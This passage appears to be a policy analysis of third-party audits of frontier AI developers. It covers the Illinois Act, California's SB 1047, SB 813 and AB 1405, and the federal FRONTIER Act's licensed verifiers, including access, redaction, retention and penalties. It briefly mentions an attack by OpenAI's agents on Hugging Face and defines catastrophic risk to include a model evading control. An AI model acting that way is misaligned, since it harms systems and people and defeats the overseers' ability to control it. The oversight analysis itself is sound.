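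### Whether to fix standards now

One argument for setting standards soon is that six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and the Illinois duty begins in 2028. Without common rules, each developer can negotiate its own terms and call the result an audit. Brown also argues that much of the work needn't wait, because accountants settled questions of independence and reporting long ago. He would focus on criteria for fairness, safety and robustness.

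The case for waiting is that methods for testing AI are still developing. NIST, the American standards institute, does not prescribe detailed methods in its *Outline* of a proposed standard for testing AI because those methods are changing so quickly. A fixed test can also lose its value once companies know they must pass it. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

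Virginia has chosen to study the question before legislating. In April 2026 it ordered a commission to examine whether independent verification organizations could assess AI models, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist.

Brundage and colleagues also worry about rigid rules but would not wait. They propose fixing general goals and letting the methods change, much as financial auditing standards state what an audit must achieve and leave many of the details to the auditor. This seems the better course, because many of the necessary rules don't depend on better tests. A regulator can already require auditors to disclose who paid them, what they could not see and what the company removed from the report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers much of this. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits pay that depends on the results.

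Some rules from other professions still need adjusting. In those professions, a firm's independence comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor could easily exceed that limit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher one may be necessary. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings, because many experts in the field own such shares.

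### Who should write the standards

ISO and IEC draw on experts from national standards bodies, and companies in many countries already use their certificates. But their procedures are slow, and ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, so a job applicant or patient must pay to read the rules behind a certificate. NIST plans to submit its draft to this system and expects no more influence over the final standard than an ordinary contributor to a national body.

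Developers know most about their own models and safeguards. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a series of reports from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how its members use outside assessors "where appropriate". The reports give auditors useful practical detail, but if the law's "best practices" came to mean whatever developers already do, the companies would be setting the standard for their own audits. The EU's Code of Practice has the same weakness in its definition of appropriate access.

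Standards written by auditors carry a related risk, because each profession tends to favour the work it already sells. Accountants are used to reviewing procedures and documents, and technical evaluators are used to testing models. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly designed system could overlook both the most important causes of risk and the harms that most affect people. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would give the people most likely to be harmed a direct role in audits. These people could say which harms matter to them, although they are less likely to know how to test a safety filter.

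Brundage and colleagues favour having a private non-profit body write the standards, with final approval by government. The body would also inspect auditors and could withdraw their credentials, as the PCAOB does for auditors of company accounts. To protect it from the influence of AI companies or auditors, they want many of its board members to come from outside both groups. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members. This should make the standards easier to accept abroad but would probably slow agreement.

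### Qualifying people or firms

Individuals can already earn credentials in AI auditing. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* includes a Lead Auditor certificate for people who want to show that they can audit an AI management system and lead a team. BABL AI and ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offer others. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. The British government has set aside £11 million for an AI assurance fund and asked a group of interested organisations to lay the foundations for a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework.

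An auditor who holds a personal credential risks losing it if she signs a careless report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring the lead auditor to sign improves the results. But hardly anyone is an expert in language models, virology, computer security and corporate governance at once, and a certificate in management systems doesn't show that its holder can get past a model's safeguards.

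A firm can assemble a team with all these skills, keep the records, check for conflicts of interest and buy insurance. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or other cover in proportion to their clients' turnover, which could be a heavy burden for a small organisation that audits a frontier developer. However, clients learn little from a firm's approval about the people it will send. A regime that approved only large firms could also exclude academics and small specialist groups such as METR, which have carried out much of the detailed work so far.

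ISO/IEC 42006 partly combines accreditation of organisations with requirements for individuals, by accrediting the certifier and setting minimum experience for each auditor. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with a basic credential for individuals and additional ones in subjects such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Under their proposal, organisations could earn accreditation through their staff's credentials and the quality of their procedures. People without a credential, including graduate students, could do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor.

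Their proposal suits a field with few experienced auditors, because no one person or small firm has to know everything. But it makes the lead auditor's job harder, since she must take responsibility for specialist work she may not be able to check herself.

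## Illinois: the first state law to require audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 the largest developers must hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York had considered similar rules, but none became law. The Illinois Act gives auditors a legal claim to evidence that METR and others have had to negotiate for, but it does little to preserve that evidence or to let the state see it.

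### Three earlier attempts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have needed a yearly audit. The auditor would have followed state regulations on auditing, seen unredacted documents where necessary, and signed a report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted copy and given the state attorney general the full text on request. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly could have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

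SB 1047 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, so the compliance audit would have included much of an adequacy assessment. The bill tried to make this feasible by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

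Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted the rules to depend on whether companies used a system in high-risk settings. He did not mention the audits, so it is unclear from the veto whether he would have accepted them in another bill.

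In 2025, California legislators tried again with SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the new bill did not make developers liable for harm their models caused. A draft from that summer required audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then rewrote much of the bill on the Assembly floor, and a committee heard it again on 11 September, as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records. The final law has no audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act also lost a clause requiring yearly independent audits before it became law. Legislators don't have to explain amendments the way a governor explains a veto, so the reasons for removing the audits are less clear. The delay in the California draft suggests that even its supporters doubted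 there were enough auditors.

Both laws still require a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million in California (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026), but it can limit that risk by promising little outside assessment.

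### Which companies need an audit, and from when

The audit rules in section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the first threshold, and affiliates' revenue counts toward the second. A small AI subsidiary of a large technology company would need an audit if it met the computing threshold, while an independent start-up with $400 million in revenue would not, even if its model were more capable.

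The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April to comply.

The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but does not set a deadline for the auditor's report or specify the period it must cover. A company that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029. The duty to have a framework under Illinois law also starts on 1 January 2028, so an early audit would cover only a short period. The auditor could still learn from the company's earlier conduct, because California has required frameworks since January 2026.

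The audit covers compliance with section 10, which requires the framework, a transparency report for each new model, and regular summaries, normally quarterly, of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The audit does not cover other sections of the Act, including the rule that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, so the auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedure. But the Act does not require the auditor to check whether each report reached the state on time.

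### Competence and independence

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement applies to the firm. It does not expressly require any of those experts to work on a particular audit or to lead it. An accounting firm that has previously hired specialists could claim the necessary experience and then send a team of generalists. The attorney general could argue that such a team lacks competence, but the developer first decides whether the auditor is competent, and no authority licenses or registers auditors under the Act.

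The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. It suggests that developers look for auditors early and consider firms from related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, that could acquire the expertise by 2028.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules would exclude an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, or one the developer has invested in. They leave several other cases open:

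- The Act does not define "financial interest". A firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could argue that it has none, because it owns no part of the company.
- The ban applies to the auditing organisation. If a team member owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose this conflict, but the Act does not expressly bar her from the audit.
- A court might treat the free credit that METR gets from developers as a financial interest, although METR takes no fee.
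- A developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely, and an auditor can go to work for the developer the day after signing the report.

Illinois did not adopt the American limits on selling consulting to audit clients or the EU's ten-year limit for auditors of online platforms. Its ban on result-based pay also does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to please a client in the hope of being hired again, an incentive Andersen had with Enron.

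### What "reasonably necessary" covers

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work. These materials expressly include unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, so she can compare the public framework with the one the staff use.

The scope of the right depends on what the auditor has to establish. Suppose again that a company promises in its framework to run a virology test before every release. To check this, the auditor needs the test logs, the release date, and proof that the company tested the version it released. She could also ask for the emails in which managers discussed the score, because she must assess the company's internal controls in her report. She would find it harder to justify asking for the model's weights, since she can establish without them that a test took place.

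The word "materials" is also narrow, since it fits documents and data but not staff interviews or time with a model that has no safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly gives auditors access to a platform's staff, premises and IT systems. An Illinois auditor could argue that nobody can write the required "detailed assessment" of internal controls without talking to the people who operate them. That seems right, but the Illinois Act doesn't specify who settles such a dispute.

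The developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may require auditors to read materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and prevent auditors from keeping or removing the materials. It may also require them to keep what they learn confidential. Latham & Watkins advises developers to prepare these protocols well before 2028 and write them into the auditor's contract.

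These precautions make sense for documents that could help a thief steal the weights. But the Act does not expressly limit them to what preventing theft requires, or prohibit the developer from using them to obstruct the audit. An auditor comparing 300 pages of test logs with a framework needs to take notes. If the developer forbids notes, she has access to the logs but can hardly use them. The attorney general might still object that such an audit does not satisfy section 10(d).

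### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each, its rationale, and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to enforce the rules;
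4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
6. the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The auditor has much discretion over the first two items. Suppose the developer released six models in a year and ran the virology test late for one of them. One auditor might call this substantial compliance with no material deviation and leave the late test out of the report. Another might call the delay material because it affected the most capable model. The Act defines neither term, and the auditing standards it refers to do not yet exist for frontier AI.

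The report must describe what the auditor reviewed, but it need not mention what she requested and did not receive. A careful auditor would disclose any refusals when describing her method, but one who wants to keep the client could leave them out, and readers would not know that the audit's scope was limited.

### A test of compliance

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that signal a possible catastrophic risk and the measures it takes in response. The Act does not set the thresholds or require the measures to work, so the audit tests whether the developer followed its own rules. The developer in the example could choose the easier virology test and pass an audit by running it on time. SB 1047 would have required the auditor to go further, because the bill made unreasonable risk itself a violation.

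Two of the law's requirements may still lead an Illinois auditor to consider whether the safeguards are adequate. First, the framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model, so the auditor can check that a review took place and read its conclusion. Second, the auditor must check compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If a company announces that its safeguards keep the risk of biological misuse low, the auditor needs some view of whether the evidence supports this. The company can defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. A cautious auditor will probably look for statements that contradict the company's own documents and leave harder scientific questions aside.

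### What the public and the state receive

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

The period begins when the developer receives the report, and the Act has no rule on drafts. A developer that dislikes a draft could delay the final version by continuing to send comments, although the yearly duty limits how long it can do so.

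The developer decides what to redact and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no right to approve the redactions or to tell readers whether they affect the audit's conclusions, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic.

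The state sees no more of the audit report than the public does. The two offices may request the report, but only "subject to the redactions" that the Act permits, so a request gives them little beyond the copy they already receive. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. However, another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' work papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them.

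These provisions are technically compatible, because a developer may hand over the full report voluntarily, a whistleblower may send it in, or the attorney general may be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. But it is odd to protect documents so carefully while giving the state no direct way to get them. The exemption may be left over from an earlier plan to give officials the full text, as SB 1047 would have done.

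Regulators need the full text to catch improper redactions. Suppose the auditor finds that the developer skipped the virology test it had promised to run on one model, and the developer removes that sentence as a danger to public safety. An official reads that the company cut a passage about biological testing, which sounds plausible. Without the original, she can't see that the passage contained nothing dangerous. Regulators under the EU's Digital Services Act receive the full report and could spot the improper redaction.

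The Act also requires the two offices to review developers' incident reports, but it does not require anyone in state government to read the audit reports.

### Nobody has to keep the work papers

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report. The Act does not require anyone to keep the auditor's work papers, and the developer's security protocols may prevent the auditor from keeping them. If she has to leave her notes in the developer's building, for instance, the Act does not prohibit the developer from destroying them.

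An accounting firm might argue that it must keep its file anyway, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and the accountants' standards include rules on documentation. The argument is reasonable, but a specialist group that does not work under those standards may not feel bound by them. It is also unclear which would prevail if the standards required the auditor to keep a document and the developer's protocol prohibited keeping it.

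If a model causes a serious accident in 2031, investigators will want to know what the auditor saw in 2028 and whether she missed a warning. The report may say that she examined a sample of test logs and found no material deviation. Without her work papers, investigators can't tell which logs she chose or whether any showed a problem. Auditors of public companies, by contrast, must keep their work papers for seven years.

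Legislators could have protected trade secrets and still preserved the evidence by requiring the developer to store the auditor's file on its own premises, sealed, for a fixed number of years. The auditor could have kept a list of the file's contents, so that she or the state could later detect a missing document.

### How long the developer keeps the report

The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". In the example above, the developer received the report on 1 October 2028. If it withdraws the model on 30 June 2030, it must keep the report until 30 June 2035, six years and nine months after receiving it.

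This calculation assumes that "a frontier model" means the model in use at the time of the audit. The words could also mean any frontier model of the developer, in which case the five years do not begin while a successor is still deployed:

| What "a frontier model" means | When deployment ends | When the duty to keep the report ends |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use at the time of the audit | 30 June 2030 | 30 June 2035 |
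| Any of the developer's models, with the last successor withdrawn at the end of 2033 | 31 December 2033 | 31 December 2038 |
| Any of the developer's models, with a new one always on the market | Never | Never |

Law firms have paraphrased the rule differently. Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that developers must keep the report for as long as "the model" is deployed, plus five years, and Skadden refers to the life of the model. DLA Piper and Latham & Watkins keep the indefinite "a frontier model". SB 1047 avoided the ambiguity with the phrase "the covered model".

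A good argument for the broader reading is that the audit examines a company, not a single model. A large developer may have several frontier models on the market when the report arrives, and the Act does not specify which of them determines the retention period. But legislators who wanted companies to keep every report for as long as they remain in business could have written that more simply, and under the broader reading, the five extra years would matter only to a developer that leaves the market.

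The date a model was withdrawn can also be unclear. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. If a developer lets people download the weights and later removes them from its website, others may still offer copies. The developer could argue that it stopped deploying the model when it removed the weights, while the attorney general could argue that the model is still deployed.

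A separate rule requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, presumably starting from publication. In the example, a developer that published on the last permitted day would have to keep the information until 31 October 2033. This rule sets a minimum retention period if a court reads the main retention rule narrowly.

A cautious developer can avoid the problem by keeping every report indefinitely, which costs almost nothing. The ambiguity matters more for a company that wants to get rid of an embarrassing report, because it could adopt the interpretation with the shorter retention period and destroy the report before anyone objected.

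### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for violations of the audit rules. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalised for failing to have the audit done, failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, or failing to follow its own framework. The list does not include failing to keep the audit report. Auditors face no penalties under the Act, even for a false report, whereas SB 1047 would have penalised them.

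A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers earn far more. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved. But it would attract bad publicity and risk a larger fine the next time, so few companies are likely to skip the audit just to save money.

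Developers can be penalized for breaking their frameworks. An honest auditor who finds a material deviation has to describe it in a report that the developer must publish and send to the attorney general, who can use it as evidence. This gives the audit some force, but it also gives the developer reason to hire a lenient auditor and to write a framework so vague that it is hard to break. Employers in New York City have a similar reason to withhold poor audit results.

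### Arguments over the law

Supporters compare the new auditors with the accounting firms that audit large companies. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, argues that such firms stake their reputation on every audit they sign, and that a single fraud can destroy a firm, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. The article also cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as further evidence that developers need outside scrutiny. The Coalition commented on the wording of the Illinois bill, so it is partly defending its own work.

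Arthur Andersen had a great deal of reputation to lose and still approved Enron's accounts year after year, which weakens the case for relying on an auditor's reputation. The US reforms of 2002 added inspections of audit firms and a duty to keep records, but the Illinois Act has neither. The comparison with financial auditing still supports the more modest claim that an auditor with a legal right to internal documents can find broken promises that nobody outside the company could see. Under the Act, the developer must hire one.

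Skadden notes that Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and describes the result as a growing patchwork of rules. The objection to state-by-state regulation is weaker for this Act than for many others, because most of it closely follows the laws of California and New York. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with those laws to need only modest changes, apart from the audits. DLA Piper sees the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard.

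Critics also worry about timing. NetChoice objected that auditors would have no accepted standards to follow. Qualified firms are also scarce. The 2028 start date leaves some time to address both problems. Skadden suggests that developers run a trial audit before the requirement takes effect, which would also show auditors what documents they need.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to the Illinois Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and so does not cover small but dangerous models. The public may also read a favourable audit as proof that a model is safe, when the auditor checked only that the company kept its promises. Supporters can answer that a limited check is better than none. That is true as long as the published summary makes the limits clear, which the Act does not require.

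OpenAI supported two California laws on AI auditors in September 2026 and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither California law requires a developer to undergo an audit, so OpenAI's support for them does not amount to support for the Illinois approach.

### California's laws on auditors

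Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. California now regulates auditors but, unlike Illinois, does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does little to regulate auditors.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and explain how they would measure an AI system's risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, for instance over conflicts of interest, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the fee does not depend on the result. Companies that hire a verifier may benefit in court, because an audit to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant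 but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by their AI.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, presents it as a flexible, voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill became weaker before his colleagues approved it. BSA, an association of software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a planned state commission and minimum safety standards and made clear that nobody has to hire a verifier. It still considered a state framework for verifiers premature, and warned that California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

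AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI unless they are on a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the duties of registered auditors, several of which fill gaps in the Illinois Act:

- The auditor must keep the evidence behind her results for at least ten years.
- Her report must disclose any part of the planned scope she did not assess and any material gaps in the access or evidence she received.
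- The people on the audit must together have the knowledge and skills it requires, so the firm's past experience is not enough.
- The firm may not audit a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client.
- The firm may not assign someone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matters under audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final text only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

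To register, auditors describe their services, methods and any certifications, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting largely by following their profession's standards. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and can remove the auditor from the register, but the public will seldom know enough about a confidential audit to complain. New York City's experience with complaints about hiring tools is not encouraging. In Illinois, however, an auditor's employees can also report misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation.

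It is unclear whether the ten-year retention rule will help in Illinois. An auditor who examines a California developer's framework for both states at once might have to register and keep her evidence. But "state law" in AB 1405 probably means California law, and the Act also exempts any audit that another statute required before the Act took effect. Illinois would do better to write its own retention rule.

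*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach under SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The two new laws may help, but so far only Illinois has made the audits compulsory. A New York bill would license AI auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to do so.

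### When federal rules could replace the state's

A developer may comply with Illinois law by following federal rules that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. California and New York have similar provisions, but Morrison Foerster points out that only Illinois requires the federal rules to include independent audits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review would not meet the Illinois standard, because the federal rules must require developers to undergo third-party audits.

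To replace the Illinois audit, a federal audit would also have to cover the developer's reporting of critical safety incidents, which the Illinois audit largely leaves out.

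## Licensed auditors: the federal FRONTIER Act and a New York bill

Under the Illinois Act, the developer judges whether its auditor is competent, and no authority can disqualify a bad one. Two bills introduced in 2026, neither of which is law, would require auditors to get government approval. The federal FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess the largest developers, and a New York bill would accredit the firms that check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

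### From "regulatory markets" to a federal bill

In April 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those goals. The reasoning, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology.

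Dean Ball, who compares such an arrangement to bank supervision, argued for a version that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, the private regulators are independent verification organizations (IVOs), and companies volunteer for certification as a mark of quality. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that companies would get protection from some legal liability in return.

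California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813 Third Reading* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. In one version, the state attorney general would have accredited the verifiers, and developers that met their standards would have gained protection against lawsuits. The bill stalled in 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later version, in which a state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. The law Newsom signed in September 2026 includes neither the protection nor the commission.

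Other states are still studying or testing IVOs. Virginia's SB 384 ordered a study, which imposes no duties on developers. Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully shield them.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have made Fathom's voluntary plan mandatory, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Every large frontier developer would have had to hire an IVO to audit its compliance with the law and the adequacy of its safeguards twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would have licensed the IVOs.

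The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision. The sponsors then dropped most of the draft, narrowed the provision, and on 23 July introduced what remained as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

### Two tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The size of the company determines which outside examinations it needs:

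| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the previous 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Examination | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
| Examiner | An auditor that the developer considers competent | For the adequacy assessment, a licensed IVO |

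A start-up with $400 million in revenue would not need the Illinois audit, but it would need a federal one if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

A company must pass both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a tier. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. With revenue below $50 million, it would not even need the compliance audit. He would put a developer in the top tier if it passed either threshold.

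The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. King also objects to this limit, because developers may learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. He would either let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold, or have the bill also count models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

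### The compliance audit

Most of the rules for the yearly compliance audit match those in Illinois, including the ban on fees that depend on the result and the seven parts of the report. However, the federal auditor would check only compliance with the developer's framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks the accuracy of the developer's public statements.

Federal auditors would have better access. They could question staff and examine systems as well as read documents. However, the developer could still forbid them to take notes, and nobody would have to keep the auditors' work papers.

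The bill also words the Illinois retention rule a little more clearly. The developer would have to keep the report for as long as "a frontier model of such developer" is deployed, plus five years. This wording supports the broad reading, in which the five years begin only once the company has no frontier models deployed.

The text is inconsistent on redactions. One clause gives federal officials only a redacted copy of the audit report on request. Another requires a developer to send the Under Secretary the full version of anything it publishes in redacted form under the same section. If the second clause applies to audit reports, as its wording suggests, it closes one of the main gaps in the Illinois Act.

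Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 90 days without a required audit could owe $90 million, far more than under the Illinois Act.

### What an IVO would have to decide

An IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares the assessment to an independent crash test. In the virology example, the IVO would have to ask whether the harder form of the test showed a rise in ability that the developer had missed.

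The IVO makes this judgement against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

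Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and fears a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If it puts the probability of the disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Two competent IVOs could estimate this probability differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The standard also allows more risk from a more useful model, and the bill does not specify how to count benefits that go mainly to the developer. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could reduce the disagreement between IVOs.

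### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. No plan for testing models can ensure that they are safe, so the second condition is impossible to meet if read literally. The Under Secretary would have to read it as requiring a sound plan.

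Fathom praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. Each applicant proposes its own method, and IVOs can improve their methods as the science develops.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves materially misleading or inaccurate, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if a change compromises its independence. An IVO also loses its licence if its methods become obsolete or it breaks its duties under the Act.

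The final ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that a model it verified does not reach the acceptable level of mitigation. The IVO can avoid losing its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. IVOs would therefore have good reason to put their warnings in writing. They might also recommend too much, so that one of their recommendations covers whatever later goes wrong.

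An IVO may give parts of an assessment to specialists but remains responsible for all of it. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence and hire METR to test the models. METR would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

### Access and its limits

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. It could be penalized up to $1 million a day for refusing. The bill does not mention model weights or versions without safeguards, but an IVO assessing safeguards against biological misuse has a much stronger claim to both than a compliance auditor in Illinois.

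The developer may impose reasonable security rules if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It could keep its model weights on its own servers and watch the IVO's staff use them, but it could hardly justify banning notes about the date of a test. The wording does not mention public safety, though. If the test answers include a recipe for a pathogen, the developer should be able to control copies of it even if it is not a trade secret.

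An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information, which the Illinois Act does not require. Its responsible partner would have to sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

### What happens after a report

The IVO sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't remove a finding from the final version before officials see it. The bill does not regulate drafts, so the developer could still press for changes to one.

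Within 14 days, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to state whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its own report with a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion on its response. By the same deadline, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

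An IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days if it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections are no longer enough, or that the developer's account has become inaccurate. The developer has seven days to reply to the IVO, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The reply and the opinion must both reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the supplemental report.

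If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model for an initial period of up to 45 days.

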